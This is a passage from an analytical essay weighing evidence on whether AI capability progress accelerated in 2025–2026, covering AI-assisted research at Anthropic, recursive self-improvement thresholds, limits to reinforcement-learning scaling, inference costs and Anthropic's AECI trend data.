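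Researchers may also be producing code that hardly matters. Staff at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single check. In the models, researchers stop adding code when their time would be better spent elsewhere, but in practice they may carry on because writing code with AI is fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these problems invalidate the conclusion. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, he argues, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush accepts that researchers at Anthropic may well have doubled their output, but he objects to being so confident based on one number.

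Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa argues that verbose code can't account for most of the rise after 2025, because AI was already writing most of the code by then and the newer models didn't seem much wordier. This is a decent argument about verbosity, but it is weaker against the charge that the extra code is useless, since useless code could easily increase as the tools become cheaper to use.

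Research also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity rises, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research with the same computing power.

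The next table applies both steps to Anthropic's three quarters. The last column counts only a third of the new lines, the share left after Rush's two discounts.

| Quarter | Code per person against 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed if a third of the lines count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.41 | 1.62 | 1.20 |
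| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.31 |

The threefold discount gives 0.95 for late 2025, which seems too low unless AI was slowing Anthropic down at the time. For early 2026, though, the discounted figure of 1.20 matches Amodei's February guess, and the undiscounted 1.62 is far above it. Either a lot of the new code was worth little or his guess was low.

Anthropic's official estimates have risen since. In April it said that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering and less in research judgement. According to the Substack thezvi, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled in October and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, which puts AI's own effect near 1.8 times. That is close to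 Kwa's undiscounted figure for the spring, but METR relied on data from the same company, and Kwa works at METR.

By the same rule, AI would have had to make researchers about three times as productive in 2024 to speed up research by the factor of 1.9 that the ECI break requires. The multiple would be higher if larger training runs supplied part of the progress. If all of the help came through coding, code per person would have had to rise about tenfold. Anthropic measures its eightfold rise from a baseline that includes 2024.

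### Whether the help feeds on itself

An uplift of 1.8 could be a lasting gain or the start of a runaway one, depending on whether each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, sets out this condition.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, on the basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Greater efficiency has two effects on further progress. It uses up the easy ideas, and it makes models better, which then do more of the research. The process sustains itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

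$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research effort, so it measures how much progress a company gets for its effort. The second is the proportion by which research effort rises when models gain one ECI point. The third is how many ECI points models gain each time efficiency improves about 2.7-fold (one unit of its natural logarithm).

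Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, based on Epoch's data. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. At 15% per point, that raises research effort by about 1%, which is just enough to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency.

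They then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had found no clear benefit from AI. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity has grown by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Because this is below 15%, they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

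The fourfold figure is self-reported, comes from people using Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and covers only labour. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold gain in labour makes research about 2.1 times as fast, or 5% per point. These corrections mostly put the loop further below the threshold.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency across the whole of training improves tenfold a year, instead of threefold. With that number, the first term is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their own estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows ninefold a year while efficiency still triples, the threshold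 rises to about 31%. These inputs make "not yet self-sustaining" a reasonable best guess, but they support it only weakly.

The loop matters even below the threshold. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI could therefore speed up progress considerably, but keeping up that pace would still require growing staff and computing power. The paper also predicts that the return per point will rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. This calculation leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more computing power and would strengthen the loop.

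The paper also describes how a loop that passes the threshold could stall. AI may improve only some parts of model training, probably the ones where a program can quickly check whether a change has worked. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each taking half of the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them to a tenth. Total computation falls to 55% of its original level. Another tenfold improvement in the same stage brings it only to 50.5%, and further work on that stage can't bring it below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". On a chart of capabilities, it would look much like a one-time change of method.

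## Whether the gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking run out

Reinforcement learning's share of the compute budget can grow from small to large only once. People who call the gain from reasoning models one-time therefore expect progress to return to roughly its old pace when reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training.

If these gains run out and progress returns to its old pace, models would keep their lead over the old trend. That lead could be large. If time horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about 11 times as long as they would have been, a gain that would take another two years at the old pace.

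### Catching up with the budget

Josh You made this argument for Epoch AI in May 2025, using the few numbers that companies had published. OpenAI had said that o3, released four months after o1, took ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning compute for reinforcement learning. Josh You used DeepSeek's R1 as a guide to the amounts of compute involved, since it scored about as well as o1. Epoch estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ in total.

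That leaves a gap of about 170 times. In You's scenario, compute for reinforcement learning keeps growing tenfold every three to five months, while total training compute grows about fourfold a year. At those rates the gap closes in 8 to 15 months, and You expected the two to converge by 2026.

Reinforcement learning compute would grow much more slowly once it could grow only as fast as the overall training budget. Tenfold growth every three to five months amounts to between 2.4 and 4 factors of ten a year, while the budget's fourfold yearly growth amounts to 0.6 factors of ten. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's training curves suggested to Josh You that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of benchmark points. If so, the yearly gain from scaling reinforcement learning would shrink to between a quarter and a seventh of its previous size.

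Dario Amodei described the same window in a January 2025 essay, which You quotes. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", when a new method is early on its curve and improves quickly. He presented the situation as temporary, though he had good reason to sound optimistic about the method.

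In You's view, the timing was uncertain in both directions. Developers might run short of hard and varied problems before they ran short of chips. They might also need so many side experiments to find out which problems and rewards work that the cost of the main training run would understate the total. But most of the early progress might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress could stay fast after the growth in compute had slowed.

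### The price of the next tenfold step

Five months later, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord worked out how much further increases would improve performance. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, one plotted against compute for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but both axes are logarithmic and cover almost exactly a 100-fold range.

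Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, so the training line is about half as steep. Ord concluded that raising a score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, but only 100 times the inference compute. At that rate, ten times the reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy about as much as three times the inference compute.

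The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per 100-fold increase in compute, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies about 7,400 times as much for the same 60-point rise. All three figures are far above 100.

Ord also compared finished models. In OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well, as his rule predicts for a tenfold difference in reinforcement learning. On GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, o3 likewise needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This second comparison supports the rule less strongly, because Ord has to assume that OpenAI again used ten times as much reinforcement learning for GPT-5 as for o3.

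The extra compute such a step needs depends on how much reinforcement learning already uses. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction *s* of the pre-training compute, making it ten times larger while holding pre-training constant multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10*s*)/(1 + *s*). The last column below shows how long a budget that grows fourfold a year would take to cover the increase.

| Reinforcement learning before the step, relative to pre-training | Total training compute rises | Time at fourfold growth a year |
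|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | less than a month |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 10 times as large | 9.2 times | 19 months |

By Ord's figures, each row represents about the same improvement, around 16 points on the AIME in the middle of its range. Early on, developers got this improvement at almost no extra cost. Once the two stages are equal in size, the same improvement takes more than a year of budget growth.

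Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation through reinforcement learning would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, Ord compares the increase to replacing every chip with five data centres as large as the original one. His estimate combines two rough conversion rates, so errors compound. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, the answer would be about 30,000.

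He allowed for one more jump beyond GPT-5 from another tenfold increase, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Paying for longer thinking

If Ord is right, longer thinking is the main way left to turn more compute into better results, and it costs money every time a model is used. It also started out cheap. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) put the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at less than a cent. Developers could therefore spend many times more on an answer before users noticed the cost.

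In a discussion with readers, Ord estimated how far inference could grow before people could no longer afford it. Many people pay about $20 a month, less than a dollar a day. A thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to something like $1,000 a day, which hardly anyone could afford. He thought $10 a day was near the limit for most people, which left room for one tenfold increase. After that, inference per question could grow only as fast as computing became cheaper, about threefold a year.

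Some readers disagreed with Ord, arguing that people will pay far more for a model that can finish a week's work than for one that answers questions, and that a company would compare its price with a salary. Ord accepted that this might be true in fields such as programming but doubted that it would be true more widely.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues instead that the cost of a given ability falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. That December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 charges more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch thinks such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

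The price is falling because smaller models learn from the reasoning of larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips and the software that runs models keep improving. At Epoch's rates, something that costs 100 times too much today would reach an acceptable price in two to three years. Epoch warns that the trend may slow, since a very small model probably can't be a good general agent, and that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models that have learned from larger ones.

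Both arguments can be correct, because Epoch describes the price of matching last year's ability and Ord describes the price of extending the frontier. The frontier matters more for explaining the speed-up, since the ECI and METR's time horizons don't account for cost. A cost limit would show up in those measures only if companies stopped building models that need expensive settings, or if testers could no longer afford to run them.

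### How firm the exchange rate is

Epoch AI also thinks Ord may have underestimated what reinforcement learning can still deliver. He estimated his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. When OpenAI made o1 and o3, this stage used so little compute that developers had little reason to make it efficient, and they have probably improved it a good deal since. They have also spent much of the added effort on new kinds of task, which AIME scores don't measure.

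Ord linked the poor returns partly to how little information reinforcement learning provides, which is less than a ten-thousandth as much per unit of compute as pre-training. A reader pointed out that a constant handicap shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope, and Ord accepted the correction.

Longer answers are a better explanation. R1-Zero's attempts got longer at a fairly steady rate during training, so each step used more compute than the last, and total compute grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, that alone makes the line half as steep. A developer could avoid some of this by limiting the length of attempts. The reader who raised the objection guessed that reinforcement learning would need one and a half to two times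 as many factors of ten as pre-training, while Ord's figures imply three times as many.

The published experiments are more careful than the charts, though on a much smaller scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how a model's success rate rises with training. They fitted

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

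*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, *R<sub>C</sub>* is the rate after an amount of compute *C*, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain with ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 99% with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute from *C*<sub>mid</sub> therefore adds 41% of the possible gain, and the next adds only 8%.

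Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and found that it closely predicted the second half. This supports the view that reinforcement learning has diminishing returns and a ceiling for any given model and set of questions.

The ceiling rose, however, when the researchers changed the training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI points out that performance also climbed more than twice as steeply with the team's best recipe as with the algorithm DeepSeek had used. Companies change recipes, questions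 and base models all the time, so a plateau in one training run doesn't mean the best models have plateaued.

### Whether better base models keep the method going

The result with the larger model suggests that reinforcement learning and pre-training each make the other more effective. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between people, then trained them on examples of written-out search, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions.

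Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the success rate by a roughly fixed amount, as in OpenAI's charts. Models pre-trained on more tokens started with a higher success rate and gained more from each tenfold increase. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics.

According to the law Shen and colleagues fitted, the best share of a training budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% to about 28%. In a direct comparison, the best share for their smallest model rose from 5% to 32%. If large language models behave similarly, reinforcement learning can keep adding to progress after its share stops rising, though more slowly than during the catch-up, provided that developers enlarge both stages together. But these were chess models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so we can't tell from them whether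 28% is the right share for other models.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, the gains end when the model does all of those things reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared them with the originals. Single attempts at mathematics succeeded more often after training, but the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts was usually lower than the original's. The trained model had become better at the approaches it used most and used others less.

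The opposite happened on a puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved. After training, the success rate of Qwen, one of the two models, rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on single attempts and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. In a separate check, 12.7% of Qwen's answers after training used an approach absent from its 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so Qwen may already have had a low probability of using some of those approaches before training. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose correct moves in hard puzzles, including moves it had previously given less than a 5% chance, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

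This leaves uncertainty about how far the method can go on hard tasks. Cheng and colleagues also found that how well a fitted curve predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A forecast based on AIME curves could therefore be far too high or too low for long software tasks.

The only recent account from a large company is favourable but limited. Meta reported that the success rate of its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps. But Meta measured this on the training problems, and steps aren't the same as compute. Meta also said it could match the abilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, base models were still improving quickly.

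### Two S-curves multiplied

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* reaches a slowdown by a different route, from METR's data and with no figures for compute. The paper treats ability as a product of technologies, each of which follows an S-shaped curve. In the general form,

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

where *x* is time, *k* is the number of technologies, *α* is the delay between one and the next, and *σ* is the S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The table shows two technologies with a delay of 4.

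| Time | Older technology | Newer technology | Product | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 30 times |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 12 times |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4.7 times |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.8 times |

After time 4, the older technology can at most double, but the product of the two still grows almost 100-fold by time 10 because the newer one is improving. With noisy data and few points, the middle of such a curve can look exponential. Growth ends quickly once the newer technology levels off too.

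In the paper's fit, the reasoning curve reaches its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless a breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time.

Growth falls in every row of the table, and with this formula it always will, because an S-curve's percentage growth only declines. The formula therefore can't produce a speed-up like that of 2024 unless the reasoning curve joins the product partway through. The paper lists other weaknesses in the model, which has more parameters than METR's, was tested only on the data used to fit it, and assumes that the two technologies multiply. A 2026 conference version, *Position*, still claims that growth isn't exponential and adds a call for stricter tests of AI forecasts.

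One such test came almost at once, when the next model released after the analysis landed off the paper's predicted curve, as the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) shows. METR's figures give a rough sense of the size of the miss. GPT-5's horizon was about 3.5 hours on the newer tasks, and doubling every seven months, the old pace, would have raised it to about 6.5 hours by February 2026. That month, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or a little over 7 without the public tasks. Growth had at least kept up with the exponential that the paper rejected.

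The forecast for the second half of 2026 is harder to check. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, a month before the reasoning curve is supposed to pass its midpoint. The data behind the paper's forecast therefore can't show whether the plateau arrived.

Astral Codex Ten argues that people tend to predict too early that trends will level off. United Nations forecasters kept making this mistake with falling birth rates, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. For a trend that nobody understands, the post recommends assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is *T* years old, the chance that it survives another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). If rapid scaling is counted as seven years old, the chance that it ends within two more is 22%.

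That rule gives less reason to expect the faster pace to last, because the pace was only about two years old when the post appeared. By the same formula, it had a one-in-three chance of ending within a year. Josh You and Toby Ord also identify a specific quantity that has to stop growing so fast, so the best answer to them is evidence about that quantity.

### The forecasts and the record to late 2026

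Companies have disclosed little about it. The table gives the published figures and estimates for reinforcement-learning compute.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Relative to pre-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ operations | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ operations | under 1% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
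| DeepSeek's R1 | about 6 × 10²³ operations | about 20% | Epoch AI |
| xAI's Grok 4 | not published | about 100% | Ord |

The two smallest are poor guides to frontier models, because Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by stronger models. Even for DeepSeek, the best documented case, the estimates differ about fivefold. At the rates Josh You assumed, that difference alone moves the date of convergence by three or four months.

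Grok 4 is the only leading model whose developer has indicated that reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, in a chart xAI showed at the model's launch in July 2025. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that level but probably weren't far off. Anthropic removed its own figures from METR's published assessment. Outsiders therefore can't say when, or whether, the leading companies reached the point where expanding reinforcement learning further becomes expensive.

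If You's timetable was right, the slowdown should have begun to show in the models of 2026.

The gains haven't visibly run out on the ECI. Epoch's rate for reasoning models up to September 2026 is 14 points a year, only slightly below the 15.5 it found for the period that ended in December 2025. But a two-year average can hide a recent slowdown. If progress had fallen to the old 8 points a year in January 2026, the average would have dropped only from 15.5 to about 13.

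METR's comparison is more useful here because it splits the data at October 2025. Whether the pace rose a second time after that date is in dispute, but even METR's lowest estimate puts the later pace at 1.1 times the earlier one. The comparison shows little sign of a drop as large as You's arithmetic implies for reinforcement learning.

The record counts against You's timetable more than against Ord's. Ord expected one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If reinforcement learning had already matched pre-training by then, a total training budget growing fourfold a year wouldn't cover that increase until about November 2026, so the slowdown he predicted isn't overdue yet.

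The lack of a slowdown also doesn't show that AI-assisted research has become the main source of progress. Reinforcement learning may have reached parity with pre-training later than You supposed. Developers may have found better recipes and more varied training tasks, as Epoch suggested, or improved their base models, as Meta reports. They may also have let models think for longer and accepted the cost.

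AI-assisted research would work mostly through better recipes, tasks and base models. If a lab's training became twice as efficient in 2026, the benchmark scores would look the same whether people or models had found the improvements. Telling the difference would require the lab's records of who did the work and an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI.

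## Whether progress sped up a second time from late 2025

A single change of training method should speed up progress once, whereas AI that does a growing share of the research should keep speeding it up. A second speed-up from late 2025 would therefore be evidence for AI-assisted research as the cause, but not proof, because another new method or one unusually large model could have the same effect.

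### The public trend

On Epoch's index, the best released models have stayed close to a straight line since the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI fitted a line rising 14 points a year to 13 record-setting models, the last of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. None of the six records since November 2025 is more than 1.6 points from the line. Extended to 3 September, when OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the line reaches 165.3. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives that model a score of 166.

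The rate of progress could have changed modestly even though a straight line fits this well. The table splits the record at two dates, two months apart, and gives the rate between the first and last model of each part.

| Split at | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025) | 12.8 points a year | 17.3 points a year | 1.4 |

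GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, so splitting the data at GPT-5 Pro makes progress look slow before that point and fast after it. The public data are consistent with either no acceleration or one of about 40%, but they rule out a doubling. If the best released models had gained points at double the earlier rate, or 25.6 a year, from October 2025, the record in September 2026 would have been about 173.

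### Anthropic's own series

The case for a second speed-up comes mostly from AECI, a measure Anthropic reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its tests of each new model. Anthropic introduced AECI in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is larger than its Opus line and was not released to the public.

Anthropic applied Epoch's method to hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with scores for about 300 models. Few benchmarks and models appear in both the internal and the public data, so an AECI score can't be read as an ECI score. Anthropic plots only its own models that set a record, each at its best setting. Like Epoch, it fits a line with one bend, but Anthropic chooses the breakpoint itself. It then reports the ratio of the two slopes.

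For Mythos Preview, this slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line then depends on a single new model two months after the break. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic said its greatest doubt was whether another reasonable choice of benchmarks would have given a different result.

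Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later. In its card, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter. Later cards continue the series.

| Model | Date of card | AECI (95% interval) | Position according to Anthropic |
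|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 155.5 | on the old trend |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | above the old trend |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | above the old trend, no further bend |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 161.98 (158.2 to 169.0) | above the old trend, on the one since Mythos Preview |

Anthropic recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds a model, so scores from different cards are only roughly comparable. The set for Opus 4.8 had only 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25. Anthropic reported scores on that set of 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

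Anthropic's latest estimates, at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, are both below METR's 1.9.

### What one jump does to a slope ratio

A one-off gain raises the slope ratio even if the underlying pace never changes. If Anthropic's models had kept improving at 13.6 points a year and gained 5.8 extra points once, with Mythos Preview, the ratio would depend only on how long after the breakpoint it was measured.

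| Time since the breakpoint | Gain at the old pace | Gain with the jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview) | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4.4 months (Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview) | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 27.2 | 33.0 | 1.2 |

The first two rows are close to Anthropic's range of 1.86 to 4.3, so the April figures are weak evidence of whether the pace had changed. The ratio is more informative later, because after a single jump it should have fallen to about 1.4 by October 2026. A fitted line would give 1.5 or 1.6, because it gives more weight to a jump in the middle of the year than a comparison of endpoints does.

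Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 is therefore about what one jump would produce, and 1.7 is slightly more. METR's 1.9 is harder to explain this way. It implies a gain of about 25.8 points in a year. The old pace accounts for 13.6 of those points and the jump for 5.8, which leaves 6.4 from something else. At 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, only one point is left over.

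### What Anthropic gave as the cause

In April, Anthropic attributed the bend to human work. It interviewed the staff involved and reported that they had made the advances behind Mythos Preview without significant help from the models of the time. It said this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive.

It argued that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models. It also said that several research contributions by Mythos Preview that were first claimed to be major looked smaller when Anthropic followed them up, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

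The remaining argument concerns productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity, ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported for Mythos Preview. That implies progress rises with productivity to the power of only about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed progress up by about 1.3 times. Greenblatt put the effect of a true fourfold gain much higher, at about 1.75 times. Nobody has measured this exponent well, and Anthropic has a reason to prefer a low one, because it would have to tighten its safeguards if progress doubled. Even with Anthropic's exponent, the twelvefold gain its staff reported in October would speed progress up by about 1.6 times.

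The explanations changed over the summer. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that AI was providing a "meaningful acceleration" of its work, still mostly in engineering, but not a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It also saw no sudden rise in internal use when Opus 5 arrived, which it would have expected from a model much more useful for research. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the phrase "early signs of potential acceleration" from its August risk report, but still judged that AI had not doubled the pace.

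This sequence is plausible if AI's help arrived late. Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own training, so it could have helped only with models that Anthropic developed after starting to use it. Testers had some reason to expect it to be useful. On an unpublished machine-learning task, it rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the insights. But the task suited AI unusually well, because the model could quickly check whether an idea had worked.

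### The larger-model explanation

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have raised its training compute by an unusual amount. AI might have been learning general skills that make ever longer tasks easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to move three times as fast. Todd found the fluke and the extra compute most plausible.

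Todd's evidence for extra compute was that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests it is about five times as large. A company that spends far more than usual on one model brings forward later gains, and it can't keep raising its spending at that rate.

Extra compute could explain the whole jump. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that models gain about 6.5 ECI points each time training becomes about 2.7 times more efficient. If extra compute has the same effect as extra efficiency, a jump of 5.8 points needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the trend would have supplied. At fourfold growth a year, that is about eight months of extra growth. A fivefold increase would add more than 10 points. But price is weak evidence of a model's size, since a company can charge more for a model that has no equal, and Anthropic hasn't published the compute it used.

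The best support for the size explanation came from Opus 4.7, a smaller model released nine days after Mythos, which fell on the old trend line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this to mean that Mythos was above trend because of its extra size. If the research advances of that spring had been general, they should have lifted Opus 4.7 too. This test is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic may have settled on the training recipe for Opus 4.7 before the advances were ready. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had probably waited longer than usual to evaluate Mythos. If so, Mythos's date on the chart is too late, and the true jump was larger than 5.8 points by about one point for each month of delay.

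Opus 5 is the main evidence on the other side. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and although it came from a smaller line, it matched Mythos 5 within two months. That should not have happened if only a model of Mythos's size could reach that level. Anthropic may have found improvements that worked at both sizes, or it may have trained Opus 5 on answers written by its larger models. It may also have made Opus 5 larger than earlier Opus models, in which case the comparison shows little.

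The later models rule out a fluke. They also count against the idea that Mythos Preview only brought forward progress that would have come later anyway. If Anthropic had made no further progress, the old trend would have caught up with Mythos Preview by about 10 September, but Mythos 5.1 was still above the trend on 1 September.

### A higher level or a faster rate

The writer Ramez Naam concluded in September 2026 that capability had risen to a higher level but was not improving any faster. On this reading, Anthropic's models jumped in capability and then kept improving at about the old pace. A larger model, or any other one-time gain, would produce the same pattern.

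The scores of Anthropic's released models fit this reading well. Between 9 June and 1 September, the old line rose by about 3.1 points, while the best scores stayed between 161.3 and 162.1. If the rate had doubled, the best scores should have risen by more than six points. The models may even have lost some of their lead over the old line, but each interval in the table is at least eight points wide, so differences this small could easily be noise.

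Anthropic calculates the ratio using only models that advance the record. It also left out Opus 5, because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. A summer without a clear record therefore leaves the published ratio unchanged until the next record, whose later date pulls the slope down. Readers could easily have taken the unchanged ratio in July as evidence that the faster pace was continuing.

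The three unreleased models behind METR's estimate are the main evidence against Naam's view. They lifted the ratio above what a single jump explains. Anthropic finished them after using Mythos Preview internally for months, so they are the first models on which AI-assisted research could plausibly have had a large effect. They could also be even larger than Mythos 5, but METR's published version omits their sizes.

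### Why public and internal trends can differ

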